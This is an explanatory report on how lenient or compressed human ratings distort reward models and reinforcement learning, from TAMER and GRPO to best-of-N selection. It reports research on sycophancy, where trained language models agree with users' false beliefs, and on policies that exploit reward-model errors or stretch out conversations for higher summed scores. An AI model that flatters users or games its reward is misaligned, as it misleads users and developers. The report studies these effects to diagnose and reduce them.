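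Suppose a trainer who mainly uses rewards responds to 90% of correct moves and only 10% of incorrect ones, and never gives the wrong feedback by mistake. If the agent makes 50 moves of each kind, it gets 45 rewards, 5 punishments and 50 silences. Of those silences, 45 follow incorrect moves, so silence from this trainer usually means the move was wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who mainly punishes would usually mean it was right. Loftin and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that estimates each trainer's strategy and interprets silence accordingly.

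The example also casts doubt on reward positivity as a measure of leniency, because a count of rewards and punishments alone can't distinguish a lenient trainer from a strict one who rarely punishes. Rewards made up 90% of this trainer's responses, although half the moves were wrong and every response was accurate. Some of the positive bias in the earlier experiments may come from people who criticised by saying nothing. That can't explain all of it, since Loftin and colleagues found that most online workers gave both rewards and punishments.

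### Which of these problems affect language models

Like TAMER, RLHF relies on a learned model of human approval, but positive circuits are less of a problem for language models. RLHF's reward model usually gives one score to a finished response, so writing another paragraph doesn't earn a lenient annotator's bonus a second time. A constant bonus would also cancel out in pairwise comparisons.

That protection disappears if developers add up scores over a whole conversation or over the steps of a long task. Suppose an assistant solves a problem in two turns and scores 0.9 on each, for a total of 1.8. If it stretches the same problem over five turns and scores only 0.6 on each, the total is 3. A model trained to maximise the total would learn to drag out the conversation, just as Kermitbot's trainers could accidentally teach it to stay in the maze. Using the average score per turn, or a single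 score for the result, would remove this incentive.

Policy-dependent feedback could affect language models even when people score each response only once. An annotator who is used to a weak model may give a mediocre answer a high score, then give a similar answer a lower score after the model improves. If developers combine both sets of scores, they will mistake the change in the annotator's expectations for a difference in quality. Comparing two answers side by side should reduce the problem, because the annotator can judge them against each other rather than relying only on memory. These claims are inferred from experiments with virtual dogs and may not hold for trained annotators with written guidelines.

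Missing feedback is a problem wherever giving it is optional. Some chatbot users may click thumbs-up for good answers and ignore bad ones, while others respond only when something goes wrong. If developers discard every unrated answer, they lose most of the first group's criticism and most of the second group's approval.

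## What a reward model can learn from compressed ratings

A reward model can learn only from differences between ratings. If every answer in its training data had a thumbs-up, it could do no better than predict a thumbs-up for everything. Feedback is rarely that uniform, but a developer whose users approve of nearly everything learns much less from each rating than one whose users are harder to please.

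### The most a rating can convey

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a rating can convey. The entropy of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the approval rate. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. A rating can't convey more about an answer's quality than its own entropy, and it usually conveys less, because people disagree and click carelessly.

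An approve-or-disapprove rating can carry at most 1 bit of information at a 50% approval rate, 0.88 bits at 70% and 0.19 bits at 97%. Moderate generosity therefore loses little information, but at 97% a developer needs more than five ratings to match the most that one rating could provide at 50%.

A rating scale with more steps can convey more information if raters use all the steps. A five-star scale could convey up to 2.32 bits per rating if raters gave each score equally often. If 85% of ratings are five stars, 10% are four, 3% are three, and one and two stars get 1% each, the maximum drops to 0.82 bits, which is lower than for a thumbs button with 70% approval.

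Entropy doesn't show which distinctions a scale has lost. A's rose from about 40% to 60% of Harvard's grades in ten years, but "A or not an A" has an entropy of 0.97 bits at both levels. At 40%, an A separated the strongest work from the rest. At 60%, it no longer separates that work from the next fifth, but it does separate that fifth from the weaker work below it. A developer who wants to filter out bad answers might prefer the lower cutoff, but one who wants a model to imitate the best answers would not.

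### Scores past the top of the scale

Statisticians call a measurement censored when its true value lies beyond a limit and only the limit is recorded. If two answers merit 3.5 and 4.5 out of five and a lenient rater adds 1.5 to both, the totals are 5 and 6, but the form records 5 for each. Subtracting the 1.5 afterwards gives 3.5 for both answers, so knowing exactly how lenient the rater was doesn't recover the difference.

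Some inconsistency in the ratings can help. If the rater's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 before the cap applies, the weaker answer will get less than 5 about half the time and the stronger one about 2% of the time. Over many ratings, the two answers average about 4.8 and 5.0. The cap shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.2, but a developer who knew how much the ratings varied could estimate the original gap. This works only with many ratings of the same answers, or of answers similar enough to treat as the same.

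### The cost in ratings

The number of ratings needed to tell two approval rates apart, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each answer. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The last column of the table gives the number of direct comparisons that would do the same job, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the log-odds of a thumbs-up serve as the rewards.

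| Approval rates | Ratings of each answer | Comparisons of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 39 | 23 |
| 98.5% and 95% | 394 | 23 |
| 98% and 95% | 585 | 38 |

In the last row, 585 ratings would produce about 12 thumbs-downs for the better answer and 29 for the worse one, and those 41 thumbs-downs would provide almost all the evidence about which answer is better.

The 98% and 95% answers are also closer in quality than the 70% and 40% ones, so leniency explains only part of the difference in how many ratings the developer needs. The middle row isolates the effect of leniency by multiplying the odds of a thumbs-up for both first-row answers by 28.5, which is uniform leniency on the log-odds scale. The better answer's odds of a thumbs-up are still 3.5 times the other's, but the developer needs ten times as many ratings to detect the difference. The number of comparisons needed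 stays at 23 because the added leniency is the same for both answers and cancels when they are compared.

A reward model learns patterns across many answers, so it doesn't need hundreds of ratings for each one. But it still has to learn those patterns from the same rare thumbs-downs.

Mistaken ratings also do more damage when thumbs-downs are rare. Suppose 10,000 ratings are 97% positive and 1% of all clicks are accidental. Of the 300 thumbs-downs, about 98 are accidents by users who liked the answer. If half the ratings were negative, accidents would make up only 1% of the thumbs-downs.

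Developers can correct the imbalance by giving each thumbs-down more weight. At 97% approval, a weight of about 32 makes the two kinds of feedback count equally in total, so a reward model can no longer score well in training by always predicting approval. But there are still only 300 thumbs-downs to learn from, and the 98 accidental ones also get 32 times the weight.

### When leniency cancels

Uniform leniency cancels when one person compares two answers. It can also cancel when people score answers one at a time, if the developer trains the reward model on the differences between scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, examined when this helps. They write the average score for answer a to prompt x as

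r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

where f is the part that depends on the answer and b is a shift shared by all answers to that prompt. People might, for example, score every poem a point higher than every explanation of a tax form. A reward model trained on the raw scores has to account for that point somehow, and may distort its estimate of f in doing so. If it learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, b drops out.

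Lee and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear reward model, neither learning from differences nor learning from raw scores is always better. Raw scores can be more useful when the shared shift is small and the data contain few informative comparisons. In their simulation, each situation had a usual kind of action and a rarer alternative. With no shift, the model trained on raw scores made better choices in every run where the alternative could appear. When the alternative was rare, the model trained on differences did better once the shift was large enough.

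The bonus also cancels only if it is the same in both scores, which may not be true if they come from different people. Suppose answer A merits 7 out of 10 and gets a 7 from a strict rater, while answer B merits 6 and gets an 8 from a lenient one. A developer who turns these scores into a pair will train the reward model to prefer B. If raters get answers at random, such errors go both ways and mostly add noise. But if lenient raters tend to get one kind of answer, the reward model learns to favour that kind.

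### Adjusting for each rater

A common correction subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of those scores. If the strict rater averages 6, the lenient one averages 8 and both have a standard deviation of 1.5, A's adjusted score is (7 − 6)/1.5 = 0.67 and B's is (8 − 8)/1.5 = 0, which puts A ahead again.

The correction assumes that both raters saw work of similar quality. Otherwise, a rater who happened to get excellent answers will look lenient, and the correction will mark those answers down. The averages also need enough ratings. With nine ratings and a standard deviation of 1.5, a rater's average has a standard error of 0.5, half the real gap between A and B.

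The correction also cannot separate answers that a rater scored the same. If a rater gives everything a 10, the standard deviation is zero, and the correction would have to divide by it. The correction doesn't remove uneven leniency either, because a rater who favours agreeable answers will still have scored them above the others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that a bias towards sycophantic answers persisted in five strong reward models and resisted a simple correction applied inside the models.

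Another approach estimates the raters' habits and the answers' rewards together. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does this for workers of differing competence who compare pairs, and describes an earlier method, BARP, that extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for evaluators' biases. Such methods need raters to overlap or to differ in ways the model can detect. If all the raters are biased in the same direction, their agreement will look like accuracy.

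### Ties and strengths of preference

Compressed ratings are hard to turn into preference pairs because so many of them tie. In the five-star distribution above, two randomly chosen ratings have a 73% chance of being equal. The developer can discard the tied pairs, which loses most of the data, or ask people to compare those answers directly.

*SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, notes that forcing annotators to choose between items of similar quality adds noise, and that a "tie" option doesn't fully solve the problem because it is hard to define how similar two items must be to count as tied. Forced choices between equally good answers split 50–50, so each has a full bit of entropy but conveys nothing about quality. Entropy is therefore only an upper bound on how much a choice can convey about quality.

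*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated the effect of near-even preferences. It altered between 10% and 80% of the comparisons so that each option had a 40% to 60% chance of being preferred. As it altered more comparisons, the choices based on the resulting reward model got worse and varied more between runs.

Developers who record how strongly annotators prefer one answer over another can use that information to add a margin, m, to the loss, which becomes −log σ(r_winner − r_loser − m). If the reward model already scores the winner 3 points higher, the loss is 0.05 with no margin and 0.31 with a margin of 2, so training with the margin continues to push the two scores apart. Lee and colleagues cite a project in which Cui and colleagues trained a reward model with margins on pairs taken from GPT-4's numerical ratings.

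However, margins taken from inflated ratings can be misleading. On a scale where nearly everything gets five stars, the step from five to four may reflect a serious fault, while the step from three to two reflects very little. Giving both steps the same one-star margin makes the first margin too small.

Replacing scores with ranks would space the answers evenly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found that a reward model ranked answers much more accurately when its training comparisons were generated from evenly spaced scores, especially with little data. In that experiment, the even spacing gave the simulated judges clearer preferences. The result shows that larger differences are easier to learn, but not that a developer can recover lost differences by stretching the scale afterwards.

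### Ratings against comparisons in practice

Experiments on whether reward models learn better from scores or from comparisons have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which comparisons worked better for mathematical reasoning and for judging speech quality, and an earlier study of Atari games in which neither was consistently better.

In their own test on text, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 answers from a small language model, and had three existing reward models score the answers. They then trained simple scorers on 800 of the prompts and measured how much reward each scorer lost on the other 200 by failing to pick the best answer. Learning from differences did better with all three reward models' scores once the training data had at least 64 scored answers per prompt. With 512, it reduced the lost reward by 10–24%.

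That is far more answers than people could normally be asked to score for one prompt, and no people took part. The result supports using differences when scores are plentiful and cheap, as they are when another model produces them.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares two reward models fine-tuned from the same kind of model, one on human annotators' scores for single images and the other on their choices between two images for the same prompt. The developers trained an image generator with each. The one trained with the score-based model produced finer detail and fewer visible faults, and the developers adopted scores as their default. The evidence they present is a set of example images, though, and visual quality may be easier to score on a fixed scale than advice or an explanation.

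*TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested a finished reward model's judgments of robots in two formats, comparisons and separate scores. On 1,000 test cases, the comparisons correlated with human preferences at 0.55 and the separate scores at 0.42. The other models in the study showed the same pattern. This suggests that models, like people, may judge more reliably when they see both options, though the study tested how a model gives its judgments, not which human data it should learn from.

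None of these experiments deliberately varied how generous the raters were. Mathematically, comparisons have an advantage over ratings when raters are uniformly lenient and scores cluster near the top of the scale, but it is still unknown when that advantage outweighs the difficulty of judging between similar responses.

Developers can also ask raters to explain their scores. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, using a stronger language model in place of a human expert. They trained one reward model on the expert's full written assessments and another on its scores alone. The score-only reward model was much less robust. The story-writing model learned to exploit it sooner, and the reward model's scores quickly stopped matching the expert's. Written reasons can distinguish two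 stories that both got 90 out of 100, although a human expert might also soften criticism in writing.

### Group-relative training near the ceiling

Compression can also cause trouble in the reinforcement learning stage, after the reward model is finished. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the language model write several answers to each prompt. It computes an advantage for each answer:

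A = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The table shows four groups of four answers.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 |
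| 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, −0.075 |

Adding 2 to every score in a group doesn't change what a model learns under GRPO, so uniform leniency has no effect, just as it has none in a comparison between answers. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) makes the general point that GRPO responds to relative rewards rather than absolute ones. If all four answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing about which was better.

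The last row is more troubling because the fourth answer scored only 0.1 below the others, yet the model receives the same advantages as when that answer scored zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that however small the differences between scores in a group, the squares of the group's advantages add up to the number of answers minus one. That sum is 3 for each of the last three rows. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores.

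If the 0.1 reflects a small real fault, the update is in the right direction but too large. If it is an error by the reward model, training pushes the language model away from an answer that was as good as the others.

Compression makes the second case more likely if it shrinks real differences but not errors. If answers to a prompt differ in merit with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, real differences account for 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0025), or 97%, of the variance in scores. If compression cuts the spread in merit to 0.03 and the errors stay the same, the share drops to 26%. The division scales both groups to the same size, so the group with mostly random scores influences the model as much as the group with mostly accurate ones. If compression shrank the errors by the same factor, the division would undo the compression and do no harm.

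Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect an "illusory advantage" and blame it for a failure they saw in image generators. Reward models often gave similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the small spread of those scores magnified the reward models' small biases. As training went on, the scores rose while the images got worse. One reward model's biases led to oversaturated colours and another's to an unnaturally dark style.

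### Removing the division

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. In the table, this makes the update for the reward of 0.9 a tenth as large as the update for the reward of 0.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested this change on an 8-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on 10,000 WildChat prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Without the division, the model's win rate, as judged by another language model, rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts, though the error ranges for creative writing overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. This fits the explanation, since exact marking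 has no noise to amplify.

The benefit isn't universal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that, in a test on survey questions, versions with and without the division did about equally well with two answers per group, but the version with the division did slightly worse with four.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses another option, which is to divide each reward's difference from its group's mean by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts. If that standard deviation is 0.5, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 give advantages of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.15. Groups with clear differences then have more influence than groups with tiny ones.

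### Slow learning from accurate scores

Without the division, compressed scores instead make the model learn slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards for its initial answers. If every difference between scores shrinks to a tenth of its size, V falls to a hundredth of its value and this minimum time rises about 4.6-fold.

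Razin and colleagues tested a setting much like scale compression. They treated an existing reward model as the true standard of quality and made a copy that ranked every pair of answers correctly but barely separated their scores. They compared this copy with five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answers correctly. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that the copy wasn't at a disadvantage just because its numbers were small.

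The copy had a reward variance of 0.11, while the other reward models ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A language model trained with the copy improved much more slowly by the true standard than models trained with the others, even though the others were less accurate. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement by the true standard.

Accuracy still matters. With longer training, progress under the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors. Accuracy is enough when a system generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one, because only their order matters. A compressed but correctly ordered scale can therefore work well for choosing an answer but poorly for training.

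### Choosing what to train on

Some developers leave out prompts whose answers all get similar scores. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RAGEN-2*, with agents that play games, solve mathematics problems and do other tasks. Prompts with little variation in reward gave weak guidance about the task, but the penalties that keep a policy stable stayed just as strong. The penalties therefore dominated on those prompts, and the agents drifted towards stock reasoning that hardly depended on the problem.

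The proposed filter keeps the prompts with the highest reward variance. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained by a standard method, it raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of that gain came from one puzzle game, where success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, the average gain was 3.7 points, although performance fell on one of the four tasks. When the researchers made a game's outcomes mostly random, the advantage disappeared because high variance no longer indicated a useful difference.

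These rewards came from games and answer checkers. When the reward is human approval, high variance might mean only that raters were inconsistent. A filter could also discard the prompts that raters scored most generously, so faults hidden by those scores would go uncorrected.

When every answer in a group gets a perfect score, developers are tempted to add artificial failures. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding answers with a score of zero. With four perfect scores, adding one zero gives each original answer an advantage of about 0.45, and adding four zeros gives each about 0.94. The model now has something to learn from, but it still can't learn which of the original answers was best, because all four get the same advantage. The paper also found that larger advantages of this kind don't lead to better performance.

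*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Four images in a clear order get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however close their scores would have been. This improved the overall result on the researchers' own benchmark by 5.84 points and reduced the drift in style. But win rates spread out even when the images are equally good and the comparisons are close to random, so the method helps only to the extent that the comparisons are more reliable than the scores.

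### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Training concentrates on the answers that a reward model scores highest, so mistakes there do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that, under the RLHF objective, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

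If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, answers from the top tenth will make up 63% of the tuned policy's output, and its average answer will be at the 90th percentile of the original model's answers. If the reward model instead gives the top 40% of answers the same score of 0.6, as a lenient scale might, the average drops to the 74th percentile. Weakening the penalty can't raise it above the 80th, the middle of the tied group, because all the answers in that group get the same reward.

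Zhang and colleagues calculated the effects of several other errors. When a reward model reversed the order of the best answers, the policy did well at first, then got much worse as it moved further from the original model. When the reward model ranked the top tenth of answers correctly but not the rest, the policy came close to the best possible result after moderate training.

Good answers are hard to rank because their rewards are close together. If two answers differ in reward by 0.2, people will prefer the better one only about 55% of the time, and it takes roughly 780 comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* suggests that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. Filtering would reduce noise but also remove many comparisons between strong answers.

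Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, lists of specific criteria that a language model checks one by one. They had another model compare two answers and add criteria that distinguished them. Rubrics refined on a pair of excellent answers worked better than those refined on a pair of good ones. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger version of itself was 22.4% with the good pair, 26.5% with the excellent pair, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may have inflated the win rates, but scores also rose on a separate medical benchmark with criteria from experts.

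## How approval can make a model sycophantic

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and a model can either correct it or agree with it. If the correction is better by 1 point of reward, then under the Bradley–Terry formula a rater will pick it σ(1), or 73%, of the time. If the rater also gives agreement a bonus of 1.5, the correction falls 0.5 behind and is picked only σ(−0.5), or 38%, of the time. A reward model fitted to many such choices will score the agreeing answer 0.5 higher.

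This is uneven leniency, which doesn't cancel in comparisons the way uniform leniency does. Whether a half-point gap in a reward model makes a language model sycophantic also depends on what the language model would otherwise have said and on how hard developers push it towards high scores.

### How training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out this step mathematically. They start from the ideal RLHF policy described earlier, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the optimisation pressure, equal to 1/τ in the earlier notation, so a weaker penalty for drifting means a higher β.

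Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief half the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting it. When the pressure β is 1, the two responses have weights e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so agreement rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. Raising β to 2 with the same reward model increases agreement to 7.39/8.39, or 88%.

The general result is

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

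where A is 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the average of e^(βr). Both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's own responses. Since Z is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement and the weight e^(βr) are positively correlated under the starting model. In the example with β at 1, the covariance is 0.43 and Z is 1.86, which gives the rise of 23 percentage points.

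How far agreement rises depends heavily on where it starts. The table keeps the rewards at 1 and 0.

| Starting agreement rate | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues note that if the starting model assigns high probability to the correct answer regardless of what the user believes, there is almost no sycophancy to amplify. The bottom row shows that this protection holds under weak pressure but can fail under strong pressure.

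Under weak pressure, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose half the answers agree at first, and every agreeing answer earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5% are excellent and earn 3. The average correction earns only 0.15. With β at 1, agreement rises to 58%, but with β at 2 it falls to 26%, because the rare excellent corrections receive much more weight. Conversely, a reward model that favours corrections on average can still make a policy more sycophantic if a few agreeing answers get extremely high scores.

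The same thing happens in best-of-N selection, where a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If half the answers a model generates agree with the user and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the system returns a correction only when all N answers are corrections. It therefore returns an agreeing answer 75% of the time when N is two and 94% of the time when N is four. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so in this case a tiny bonus for agreement does as much harm as a large one.

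### Which rater bias causes the problem

A comparison can teach a reward model to favour agreement only if one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If both answers agree or both correct, a rater's choice doesn't show which kind of answer the rater prefers. Shapira and colleagues therefore define rater bias on mixed pairs, as the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer. In the opening example, raters pick it 62% of the time, so the log-odds are log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

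If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two kinds of answer. In that case, weak optimisation will increase sycophancy if the bias is positive.

A reward model can score agreement below correction on average even when raters prefer the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose that 80% of agreeing answers are mild, and raters pick them over a correction 65% of the time. The other 20% are dangerous, such as agreeing that a patient should stop taking a medicine, and raters pick those only 5% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 53% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × (−2.94), or −0.09. Agreement scores slightly lower on average because raters almost always reject the dangerous answers.

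Real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues show that the bias must then be large enough to outweigh the misfit. If all probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, any bias above 0.22 is large enough.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with the user. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is right. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture that ratings from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent annotators, but they didn't test this.

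### A penalty for agreement

Developers could stop the amplification by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. With rewards of 1 and 0 it gives λ = 1, which removes the advantage of agreement and returns the rate to 50%. In the example with the rare excellent corrections, the penalty is 0.33 with β at 1 and zero with β at 2.

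Of the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalised policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. It still learns which agreeing answers are better than other agreeing answers, and which corrections are better than other corrections.

But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that was sycophantic at the start will stay that way. It also requires a program that detects when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, although the belief and the endorsement can both be implicit. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

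Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. On a general knowledge test, the five reward models switched to the user's answer on 22% to 55% of these questions. Fein and colleagues then removed the internal signal for agreement. In one reward model, this cut the switching rate from 50% to 36% on general knowledge but raised it from 76% to 89% on mathematics.

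### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions where the user had either added a guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to stick to the facts. Three reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

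On 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models, so a bigger reward model didn't help within this range of sizes. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, and more optimization pressure should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

Best-of-N selection with a different language model confirmed both predictions. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the rest. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

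The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement. Some of the prompts also don't involve a mistake. In one example, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the templates the user guesses correctly.

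### Whether people prefer agreement

The idea that human raters favour agreement owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had picked, and it was right 71% of the time on new pairs.

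Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. But no feature changed the probability that an answer would be preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. These results suggest a modest bias towards sycophancy, although later papers often cite them as if they had settled its cause.

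A weakness of that analysis is that agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They examined three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

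| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The datasets differ in the bottom row, which matters most for sycophancy. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed an invalid moral claim, such as a mistaken view of who was at fault in a quarrel, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't.

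That row fits the conjecture that people who write the prompts are more biased than independent raters, since Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. But HH-RLHF has a larger overall gap than Chatbot Arena, and the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models. Researchers could test the conjecture by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same answers.

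Even where people don't reward invalid claims, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general if most of the claims in its training data are true, because people will usually approve of agreement in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data so that it contains enough cases where the user needs correcting.

People seem less fond of open flattery than of agreement. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They made a plain and a sycophantic version of each answer. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

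The reward models in the same study chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. But they disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 41% of the pairs, so they hadn't learned which flattery people liked. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on extra examples in which the sycophantic answer lost, disagreement rose to 44%, because the models already favored the sycophantic version less often than people did.

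### How much preference training adds

Even if raters favour agreement, training on their preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The table shows the change in sycophancy, in percentage points, from the copy fine-tuned on example answers to the copy trained on preferences.

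| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them in advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the advice test, for example, OLMo 3 scored 53% after learning to predict text, 84% after fine-tuning on example answers and 88% after preference training.

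Preference training raises sycophancy only if the rewards favour agreement on balance, and Shapira and colleagues found that they do so on a minority of prompts. Their penalty would help little with models that were already highly sycophantic after fine-tuning, because it would keep sycophancy at that level.

The preference data leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and in all three model families the preferred answers scored higher along it than the rejected ones. But the example answers scored about as high as the preference data on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

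These findings don't fully rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Stronger models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had themselves gone through preference training, so the open models may have picked up their raters' preferences through those answers. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them directly on ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. The evidence on earlier training stages is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that sycophancy was reported in models trained only to predict text, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models of that kind.

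Preference training can spread sycophancy even if nobody has rewarded agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on neutral data can make a model give in to users more often, depending on which model generated the training answers. The paper tested whether a model abandoned its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions under 11 differently worded challenges.

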